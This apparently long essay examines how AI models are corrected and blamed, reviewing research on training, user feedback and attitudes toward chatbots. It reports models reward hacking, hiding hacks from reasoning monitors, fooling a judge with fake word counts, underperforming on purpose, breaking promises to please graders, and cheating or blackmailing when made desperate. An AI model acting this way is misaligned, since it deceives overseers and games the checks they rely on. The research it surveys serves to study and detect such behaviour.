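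The developer in the earlier example kept the reasons on similar grounds, because they reduced invented citations. Such grounds do not show that Anthropic's attitude is wholly objective. A good maths teacher explains why a method works partly because pupils who understand it make fewer mistakes, and she is still reasoning with them. Unlike someone with a wholly objective attitude, she would be troubled to learn that her explanation was wrong, even if it had raised everyone's marks. The corresponding test for a developer is whether it would keep a bad argument that produced good behaviour.

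Anthropic also cannot learn much from whether Claude agrees with the constitution. If a model endorses the constitution after being trained on it, that may mean the arguments are good or only that the training worked. Claude's contributions to the text raise the same problem, because Anthropic had already trained the models that contributed. An objection from a model would be more informative, especially if it was new to the company and its staff came to agree with it.

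The Spec has the opposite limitation. OpenAI wrote it mainly for people, so it would naturally describe the model from the outside, even if the developers who use it feel that the model ought to know better. We cannot tell their attitude from its objective language, just as we cannot tell from a hospital's report on a patient how the nurses talk to him.

Later versions of both documents could provide better evidence of a participant attitude. Askell and Carlsmith expect parts of the constitution to look mistaken in retrospect and intend to revise it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new Spec. In the Spec, OpenAI now asks GPT to report its own disagreements too. If either company published a model's objection, the company's reply and a resulting change to the text, that would be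 stronger evidence than any number of reasons addressed to the model, especially if the change went against the company's interests.

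## What correction teaches a model: training experiments

A model that loses points for inventing a case for the tenant could learn several things. It might learn to name a case only when it has good evidence that the case exists, or it might learn to keep its lists short, or to invent only cases that sound too ordinary for a rater to look up. Any of these would raise its score with that rater, and the difference might appear only months later, when a user asks for something the training did not cover.

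Someone who takes the participant attitude wants the model to adopt the standard behind the correction. Fabiana wanted Matt to see why her independence mattered, and a tenant who sincerely reproaches a chatbot wants something similar. A manager need not care why a model behaves well, but has to predict what it will do when nobody is checking. A model that has learned only what gets penalised may then behave quite differently, so the manager also has to ask whether the model has adopted the standard.

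To find out what correction taught a model, researchers have to change something, such as what the model believes about its scoring, and see whether its behaviour changes too. Good behaviour during training isn't enough to tell them, because all the possible lessons produce it.

### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. References to such shortcuts often appear in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write, which gives developers a chance to notice them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

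*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that usually accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the drop in hacking-related words would have thought the correction was working.

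A rough calculation shows how misleading the first number is. If those features track the hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The model failed to mention about 11 of the 100 and about 46 of the 126. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the model's reasoning from the scoring. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote. The run was also small, contributed to no production model, and was not designed as an experiment.

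Parents who punish a child every time she admits to something may get a similar result, and we might call the child sly. To be sly, she must realise that her parents would object to what she did, and she must also want to keep them from knowing. The Google figures can be explained without any such realisation or desire. If reasoning that contains certain words scores lower, training favours weights that produce fewer of those words, whether or not the model represents anyone as being kept from knowing something. Dragan and Popa draw a conclusion about how to manage models, citing the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

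### Keeping a promise when the grader doesn't care

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the developer's intentions and one that only pursues a high score behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

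The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of made-up documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred, say, double quotation marks in code, and users who preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. They gave the grader and the users opposite preferences because a helpful model told only about the grader might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing. They used documents rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

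The main experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law, the results changed comparatively little during the run. So the later versions had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more impressionable.

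Quotation marks have no moral importance, but promises do. In another task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that preferred honesty, or the reverse. The two versions broke the promise at these rates, each based on about 300 attempts:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
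|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A manager who could be sure the model believed honesty was rewarded would prefer the later version, because it broke fewer promises under that belief. But someone who relied on the model's promises would have more reason to worry about that version, because it lost nearly all its reliability when something other than honesty was rewarded.

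Højmark and colleagues also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions of it that others had trained to reward-hack (cheat on tests). That training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for misbehaving, it may learn only what graders reward in that kind of situation. They cite preliminary support from a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in which training against misbehaviour carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

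The method identified the right authority on short programming tasks when the researchers tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or the leadership. But the beliefs were artificial, the tasks all involved code, and the upward trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The earlier version also broke far fewer promises after reading either set of documents than it had before, so the documents may have drawn attention to honesty in general. The differences in the table are therefore more informative than the rates. None of these results come from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

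### Telling a model that the act is allowed

Training can also teach a model much more than the fault in its examples. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code became more likely to express anti-human views in unrelated conversations, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. Training on examples of reward hacking can have the same effect. But models trained on insecure code showed little of this effect when the user in the examples had asked for the code for educational purposes. The code was equally insecure, so the difference must have come from the request.

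Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a technique. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, then test the model without it. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the added line was "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the line was about capitals instead, the model stopped using all capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

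They then trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on harmless but odd tastes, such as liking solos on an out-of-tune recorder. All three produced some emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in each case.

Tan and colleagues suggest that this works by making the examples less surprising to the model. As with the reward model, the size of the correction depends on how badly the model predicted the training text. For example, if a model gives a malicious answer a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. If an instruction to be malicious raises the probability to 50%, the loss is about 0.7, and training pushes the model less toward being malicious everywhere. The wording matters, as we would expect from this explanation. A line that mentioned errors in the code worked, but a very similar line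 that didn't mention them did not work.

A second 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a related theory by training a model to give answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts included a request for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it would have under ordinary training but gained almost none of the brevity. Asking for too much of a trait could leave the model with less of it than before training.

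Permission and excuse both affect what we can infer about someone from an act that looks bad. If the owner of an office asks a locksmith to break in, the locksmith has done nothing wrong. If he breaks into the wrong office because someone gave him a false address, he has wronged its owner but has an excuse. In neither case should we conclude that he is a burglar. The educational request resembles permission, and it seems to block a similar conclusion in training. Tan and colleagues propose that without the added line, the model "perceives" malign intent in the examples and shifts toward it in general, and that the line explains the intent away.

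The comparison has limits. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" neither permits nor excuses anything, and we would hardly think better of the locksmith if the owner had called him a crook beforehand. An excuse also has to be true, but researchers can add an inoculating line to answers that someone wrote earlier without it. Finally, a person who understood that he had permission would stop when it lapsed, but the inoculated models kept writing insecure code without being instructed to, even though most of their broader misalignment had gone.

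Inoculation also doesn't remove all the misalignment it targets. A prompt that had not appeared in training, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. Højmark and colleagues likewise describe inoculation as a partial remedy for the misalignment that spreads from reward hacking.

How developers describe an act to a model during training affects what it learns, as do the penalties and examples they use to correct it. This gives some support to explaining rules to a model, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, but only as an effective method, since a false description might work just as well.

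### Rewarded confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes rewarding a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking for disclosing its own failures, roughly the opposite of what Google did by accident. After the model answered a request, OpenAI sent it another message asking it to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored this confession only for honesty, and the confession could not affect the original answer's score.

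In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used the same weak judge for a model's answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. For example, when asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote sentences of the wrong lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

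In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers. If so, the model failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it had broken instructions in 40% of its answers, it would have failed to confess about one violation in nine.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that cheats on its answers still has reason to confess honestly, because honesty is usually the easier way to score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating is more likely to score. Once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and if an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it does better than a dishonest one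 that succeeds only half the time. They compare the arrangement to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so, and keep what it gained by cheating.

This is a strange sort of confession because the model loses nothing by making it. When a friend admits that she lied to us, we care partly because she could have kept quiet and had something to lose by speaking. We also expect her to disown the lie, but the model keeps the reward for cheating, so training gives it no reason to stop. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, and that they are mainly valuable as a "monitoring and diagnostic tool".

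An admission can be more than a diagnostic reading even when the person making it is immune from punishment. Some hospitals promise not to punish staff who report their own mistakes, and a nurse who reports a wrong dose there may still be deeply sorry about it. We would look for signs of that outside the report, such as whether she warned the patient's family or changed how she checked labels. OpenAI's training rewards only the report, so the model's confession is best treated as a diagnostic reading. Someone taking the participant attitude would also want the confession, because it is difficult to have an honest argument with someone about what they did if they won't tell you what it was.

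Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved round of training. Training generally made a model that had misbehaved more likely to say that it had failed to follow an instruction by doing so, but confessions seemed to get worse on a test that gave the model a reason to underperform. In most of those cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't clearly say that it had done so for that reason. This omission may be minor for diagnosis, but the motive is the most important part of a confession for assigning blame, because it distinguishes a deception from a mistake.

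Confessions also fail more often when a model was confused than when it intentionally broke an instruction. The tenant's invented case could easily have come from confusion, which would leave the model with nothing to disclose. Both accounts call for larger-scale trials. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about the faults it was asked about but leave out those nobody thought to ask about.

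### Giving one agent the job of safety

People also correct AI systems by changing who is responsible for what. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of AI agents, which are copies of a language model that can use tools and work on a task for some time. They changed the agents' instructions but not their weights, so this was not training. But the study bears on whether a model that behaves well when it is responsible for a whole task will apply the same standard when it is responsible for only part of one.

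In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The researchers compared the compromise a single agent chose with that of a team of eight programmers and a project manager, all running on the same Claude model.

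Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so more capable models do not reliably make teams safer or less safe.

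Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency, studied in human bystanders, to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on an ordinary team, on average, and how much of that improvement these three behaviours statistically explain.

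| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught than by an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager also wrote the document at the start, setting out what a safe program had to do. The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy on both tasks, while the lead alone worked better for some models than for others. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close the gap.

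The lead agent was responsible only in the sense of having a job, as a lifeguard is responsible for a pool before anyone gets into trouble. Nobody blamed it for earlier failures or would blame it for later ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents behaved better because someone held one of them responsible. The lead also had permission to edit other agents' work, which might explain much of the effect. The evidence about behaviour is weaker than the evidence from the scores, because another Claude model judged the transcripts already knowing how each run had ended, though it had to support its judgements with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

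Even so, the single agents' conduct is some evidence that they followed a standard beyond the literal assignment. When the system was theirs, they more often looked for harm and tried to repair it. In teams, the same models tended to treat harm outside their part as someone else's responsibility. People do this too, and we often blame them for it because we assume they knew better and could have acted. But an agent trained to stay within its instructions may be showing the restraint its developer wanted.

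### Following a norm and caring about people

Semler's account of moral agency requires an agent to respond to the facts that make an act right or wrong. Promise-keeping is a good test of this. A promise matters morally because someone is relying on it, so whether a grader rewards honesty should make little difference to whether the agent keeps it, while being released by the person who received the promise should make a large difference. The later version of o3 failed the first part of the test. Researchers could use the same method to run both parts on a model with full safety training. A model that passed both would have learned something much closer to the norm itself than to the penalties for breaking it.

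Passing the test would still not establish quality of will. One model might keep its promises because it cares about the people relying on them. Another might have a stable disposition, acquired from training, to keep promises until someone releases it from them. Both could give the same answers in every version of the test. We have the same problem with people in principle, but we know from our own case and from long acquaintance how regard for others usually develops and what else comes with it. Developers can also train a model directly on any behaviour we count as a sign of regard, which would make that behaviour weaker evidence. For the same reasons, McGeer's scaffolding would be hard to verify in a model, even if training could provide it.

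Evidence from inside a model might help if it showed that a representation of the other person's loss changed the decision. Semler could accept that as part of an explanation in terms of moral reasons, but Madva would still want to know whether the model felt anything.

These experiments also cannot establish ill will. Breaking a promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing the task does not prove that a model has contempt for the supervisor, and the silent hacks in Google's run may not have expressed a wish to deceive. If the tenant learned that raters had usually preferred longer lists, this would help explain the invented case without any malice on the model's part. The tenant could also reasonably question the company, which chose the raters and decided what they should check.

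## How people treat machines that err: conversation records, surveys and experiments

When a chatbot gives a poor answer, users most often rephrase the request or ask for what is missing. The tenant instead accused the chatbot of lying. Researchers have studied such reactions in records of real conversations, surveys, and experiments that ask people whom they blame. They have fairly good evidence about what people type and how they answer on rating scales, but much less about whether anyone resents the machine.

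### Corrections in public chat logs

Much of this research uses two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations. Neither is a random sample of users, and people who knew that strangers might read their messages may have been more restrained than usual.

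Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divided users' reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: repeating or rephrasing the request, asking for clarification, saying the answer is wrong, and saying it is wrong and explaining how to fix it. They coded 300 conversations by hand and found that rephrasing and asking for clarification were the most common.

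In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same categories to code every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them independently coded about half of the conversations, and their agreement on the detailed categories was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *WildFeedback* (2024) and *WildReward* (2026) covered far more conversations by using language models to code them.

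| Source | Sample | Coder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Second user message in 34 WildChat and 74 LMSYS conversations | People | 88% (WildChat) and 58% (LMSYS) contained feedback; praise was rare |
| *WildFeedback* | 148,715 WildChat conversations with several turns | GPT-4 | 9% showed dissatisfaction, 4% satisfaction |
| *WildReward* | Follow-up messages in WildChat | gpt-oss-120b | 17% negative, about 1% positive |

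The percentages differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that the first answer was incomplete. A stricter coder would call it a new request. Results also depend on who does the coding. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked by hand. Any estimate of how often users correct chatbots therefore depends on what counts as a correction, though complaints outnumber praise on every definition.

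None of these categories records tone. The researchers wanted material for training models, so they sorted messages by what each one revealed about the answer. "The third case doesn't exist" would go into the same category whether the tenant added "sorry to be a nuisance" or "you useless liar". Like the rater's mark, the category records a judgment of the answer but not the person's attitude toward the system.

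The logs show that people sometimes praise a model for reasons other than gratitude. Liu and colleagues noticed that people in the LMSYS data often praised a model when it had started to comply with a harmful request. The praise encouraged it to continue. Complaints can also be self-serving. *WildReward* describes users who objected when a model had rightly refused a sensitive request. But refusals explain few of the complaints overall, since fewer than 3% of the answers Liu and colleagues sampled were refusals.

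Companies can train on such feedback, but the benefits were uneven in experiments by Liu and colleagues. They trained a small model, Vicuna-7b, toward answers that LMSYS users had praised and away from answers those users had complained about. Its score on short questions stayed at 6.09 out of 10, and its score on a harder test fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Training on the tenant's complaint may therefore not improve the next model.

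### Swearing, thanking and their motives

About a third of American chatbot users have sworn at a chatbot or insulted it (Cawley, *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, 2026). The figure comes from 8 million messages, dating from September 2025 to September 2026, that users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT volunteered, according to a Ukrainian account of the same research (24 Канал, *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, 2026). In Britain, 70% of people say please or thank you to AI, and some apologise to it (Moore, *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, 2026).

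These figures are compatible, since someone who regularly says please may also swear once. The one-third figure also counts users rather than messages, so it would include someone who swore in only one of a thousand messages sent in a year.

NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which apparently describes the same research, reports that men used 33% more derogatory language than women, and that chatbots were less likely to fix a problem when the complaint contained profanity. Task difficulty could cause both the swearing and the failures, so the second finding doesn't show that swearing makes a chatbot perform worse. People tend to swear after the third failed attempt rather than the first, and a problem the chatbot has already failed to fix twice is probably hard.

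Habit explains a good deal of the courtesy. *Who is responsible?* summarises work by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who observed that people behave socially toward computers, including politely, without being aware of it. Someone who types "thanks!" to a chatbot may therefore be acting out of habit rather than gratitude. Other people are polite out of self-interest. *Does Claude Feel The Whip?* (Regev, 2026) mentions surveys in which some users admitted, a little sheepishly, that they were polite in case of a robot uprising.

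Insults have a similar range of motives. A person may swear at a chatbot to let off steam, as they would at a jammed printer, or to show off to a colleague who is watching the screen. In *Anthropic says you can't be mean to Claude. It's not about feelings* (Gold, 2026), Rosie Campbell of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems, says that people who abuse a model are more likely to be trying to get it past its safety guardrails. These people use insults the way the LMSYS users used praise. Some people are rude because they have heard that it works.

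### Whether rudeness improves the answer

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found some support for the belief that rude prompts get better answers. They put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, from very polite to very rude. The very rude versions had openings such as "I know you are not smart, but try this." GPT-4o answered 84.8% of the very rude questions correctly and 80.8% of the very polite ones, a difference of two questions out of 50.

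The advantage nearly vanished when the same researchers looked again. In a larger paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the 50-question test and found 82.6% for very rude and 82.2% for very polite prompts. They also used 570 questions from a standard test covering 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the list of tones. A follow-up, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, again used 570 questions from that test and the same four models. The percentages of correct answers in the two papers look like this:

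| Model | First paper: neutral | Very rude | Threatening | Follow-up: neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 percentage points in the first paper but did not lower it in the follow-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better under threat in the first paper and slightly worse in the follow-up. For the follow-up, the researchers reworded the threats and told the models to show their reasoning step by step, and either change could explain the difference. If changes like these can reverse the effects, neither set of numbers is a sound basis for a rule about threatening chatbots.

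The tone of the prompt had a larger effect on the length of the answers, which varied by up to 44% within a model. Part of this may be because the rude opening in the follow-up included an instruction to be brief ("Do not waste my time or give any extra text"). But one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote answers about 35% longer after the rude opening than after the neutral one.

Another team's paper, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), compared models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families and found a mild penalty for rudeness. Accuracy was higher with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, and lower in 5. The differences were mostly small, and Gemini was comparatively stable. The computer scientist Jindong Wang told Gold that the latest models are less sensitive to wording than earlier ones, so the effects may be even smaller in the models people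 use at the end of 2026.

In all these experiments, the rudeness was in the opening message, before the model had made a mistake. The results therefore don't show whether "you lied to me" would get the tenant a better second list than "the third case doesn't exist". To find out, researchers would have to let a model make a mistake, then send the same correction in several tones and count how often the model fixed the mistake.

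How users treat a model may also affect more than its accuracy on exam questions. According to Gold, Anthropic found that making Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitate desperation made it more likely to cheat on a task or blackmail someone, while making it calm had the opposite effect. The experiment didn't test insults, but a user who threatens an agent during a long job should perhaps worry more about the agent faking the result than about losing a few points of accuracy.

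### BadClaude, GoodClaude and Kant's dog

In April 2026 a programmer released BadClaude, a joke tool that lets the user crack an animated whip across Claude's window. As Regev describes it, each crack interrupts Claude mid-answer and sends it an order to hurry up that calls it a "clanker", a new slur for robots. The programmer promised a running count of how often each user had whipped Claude, so that the robots would know where to go for revenge. A video of the tool got millions of views within days. The next day someone else released GoodClaude, which praises the model and cheers it on.

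The cartoon whip does not show that millions of people resent Claude. People can enjoy cracking it without being angry, and the joke depends on everyone knowing that Claude has no body to whip. The whip is also a poor way to express blame, because the usual complaint behind it is slowness, and users can crack it at a model that is doing excellent work. GoodClaude is no better as evidence of gratitude, because its praise arrives while the model is still working, before the user has anything to be grateful for.

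Regev laughed at the video and then began to worry about how the joke affects the people who enjoy it. The worry goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that we have no duties to animals themselves, because they are not rational, but that someone who is cruel to them "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* quotes Kant's example of a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. In Kant's view, the man does the dog no wrong but damages his own humanity.

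Flattery states the argument in two premises. The first is that regularly treating animals badly makes us more likely to treat people badly. The second is that we ought to avoid doing anything that has this effect. The conclusion is that we ought to avoid treating animals badly. Several technology ethicists, including Kate Darling, have made the same argument about humanlike robots. It does not require the robots to feel anything, so it appeals to people who are sure that they don't and to people who no longer want to debate the question.

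The weak point is the first premise, a prediction about behaviour. People once made the same prediction about violent video games, and Regev grants that decades of research did not confirm it. The reply is that people ask chatbots for advice and confide in them, whereas nobody has a relationship with a random character in a game. A cruel habit toward something we confide in might spread more easily, but this is a guess about which differences matter. Familiarity could just as well teach people to behave differently with chatbots than with other people.

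The comparison with animals is weaker for users who think of Claude as a program and feel no sympathy for it. Regev points out that the FBI began tracking animal cruelty in 2016 because it often precedes violence against people, but someone who tortures a dog knows that it suffers and goes on anyway. Kant's explanation depends on this, since he says that the man must be kind to animals if he is not to "stifle his human feelings". Such users have no sympathy for Claude to stifle. The argument applies better to users who wince slightly when they crack the whip and then do it again.

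*Who is responsible?* cites some evidence that the way people dealt with a robot influenced how they then dealt with other people. It also describes an experiment with voice assistants that apologised for their errors. Male participants preferred the apologetic assistant to have a female voice, and they interrupted assistants more often than female participants did. If such habits carry over to people, those most at risk are probably women in service jobs who have to apologise for other people's mistakes, rather than victims of violence.

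Even if both premises are true, the argument only covers treating machines badly as a regular practice, so it doesn't condemn one angry message from a tenant who has fallen on the stairs. It also leaves open what should change. Flattery points out that people who accept the argument have a reason to build fewer machines that would need protection. A chatbot company, for example, might give its product less personality instead of asking users to be more polite.

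The argument also doesn't favour the participant attitude over the objective one. Campbell mentions parents who tell their children to say please to Alexa so that they grow up with good manners. Those parents worry about curt commands, not anger. Someone who spends the day giving orders to agents that never object might become a worse colleague without ever insulting an agent.

### Robots in the laboratory and on the battlefield

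In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues published the best-known early experiment on blaming a robot. Forty students each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, and played a game for a real $20 prize. Robovie miscounted their score and refused them the prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more than a vending machine. Some students argued with Robovie, not knowing that a hidden researcher was controlling it.

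Most later studies use vignettes, short stories that participants read before giving their ratings. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) ran two such studies with a total of 3,559 people. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, though they did not attribute mental states to the agents and doubted that the punishment would work as deterrence or retribution. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in all three countries were quite willing to hold the weapon responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Philosophers use the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish but there is no suitable target.

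Whether people blame a machine more or less than a person depends heavily on the scenario. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews research in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision, and treated machines and humans much alike in healthcare.

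Carro and Lagnado's own experiments concern AI agents. They recruited British and American adults online and told them a story about a person, an AI and a series of hacked bank accounts. Participants rated how much the person and the AI were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. Each version of the story had about 50 to 90 participants. The table gives the average ratings from two of their five studies.

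| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the AI to get money by hacking, and it does | 47 | 87 |
| The person asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| The AI orders the person to get money by hacking, and they do | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money, and the person decides to hack | 25 | 94 |

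The effect size here is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied among participants. It is 0.96 when the person gives the order, 0.48 when the AI chooses the method, and 1.80 when the person chooses it. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

Participants blamed the AI less when it was following orders, but did not do the same for the person. A human who hacked because an AI said so scored 87, the same as a human who ordered the hacking, while an AI that hacked because a human said so scored only 47. Participants seem to have excused the AI for having no alternative, which makes sense if they assumed that an AI cannot refuse. Many current models often refuse requests to hack banks, and people who knew this might be less forgiving.

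Participants blamed the AI no more when it chose both the goal and the method than when it chose only the method, even though in the first case it had decided that money would increase its influence over society. They seem to have cared about who chose the crime, and hardly at all about the ambition behind it. This would be odd if the ratings measured a response to ill will.

### Whether blaming the machine relieves its maker or user

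A company might hope that people who are angry at its chatbot will be less angry at the company. There is evidence of a similar trade-off between a machine and the human working with it. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham report three studies covering automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine, and in the third study, the more blame one received, the less the other did. Kneer and Christen's finding that humans were partly excused fits the same pattern. So does a 2024 finding by Joo, cited by Carro and Lagnado, that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

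People do seem to blame an AI's makers. In their fourth study, with about 80 people per version, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants blamed the developer heavily, the AI about as much as before, and the user less. The drop in blame for the user was clearest in the version where the user had merely asked for money, even though the researchers had also made that user look worse by having them leave the AI unsupervised.

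The average blame for the AI was 49 in the version where the user ordered the hacking and 68 in the version where the AI chose it, while blame for the developer did not differ significantly. So in this story at least, people could blame the AI much more without blaming its developer any less. But the developer's own conduct also differed between the versions. A cleaner experiment would keep that constant and vary only how bad the AI looked.

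These ratings also varied with how many parts the AI was described as having, which should not matter. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, the user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system, although the user had done the same thing in both cases. The two groups took part in separate studies, so some of the gap may come from differences between the participants. But if the description does affect blame, a company's lawyer could make a customer look more or less guilty by choosing how many components to mention.

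How a machine behaves after an error may also affect how people treat it. *Who is responsible?* reports that people prefer robots that blame themselves for a mistake to robots that blame the person or the team. A company therefore has a commercial reason to build a chatbot that says "my fault". If blaming the machine also reduces the blame placed on the people around it, as Meier and colleagues found, the apology might protect an employee who passed on the invented case without checking it, though nobody has shown that it would protect the company.

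### Describing the system as an agent or as a product

Companies often write about their models as if they were people with jobs, and researchers have asked whether this changes whom people hold responsible. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the company had designed a system and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

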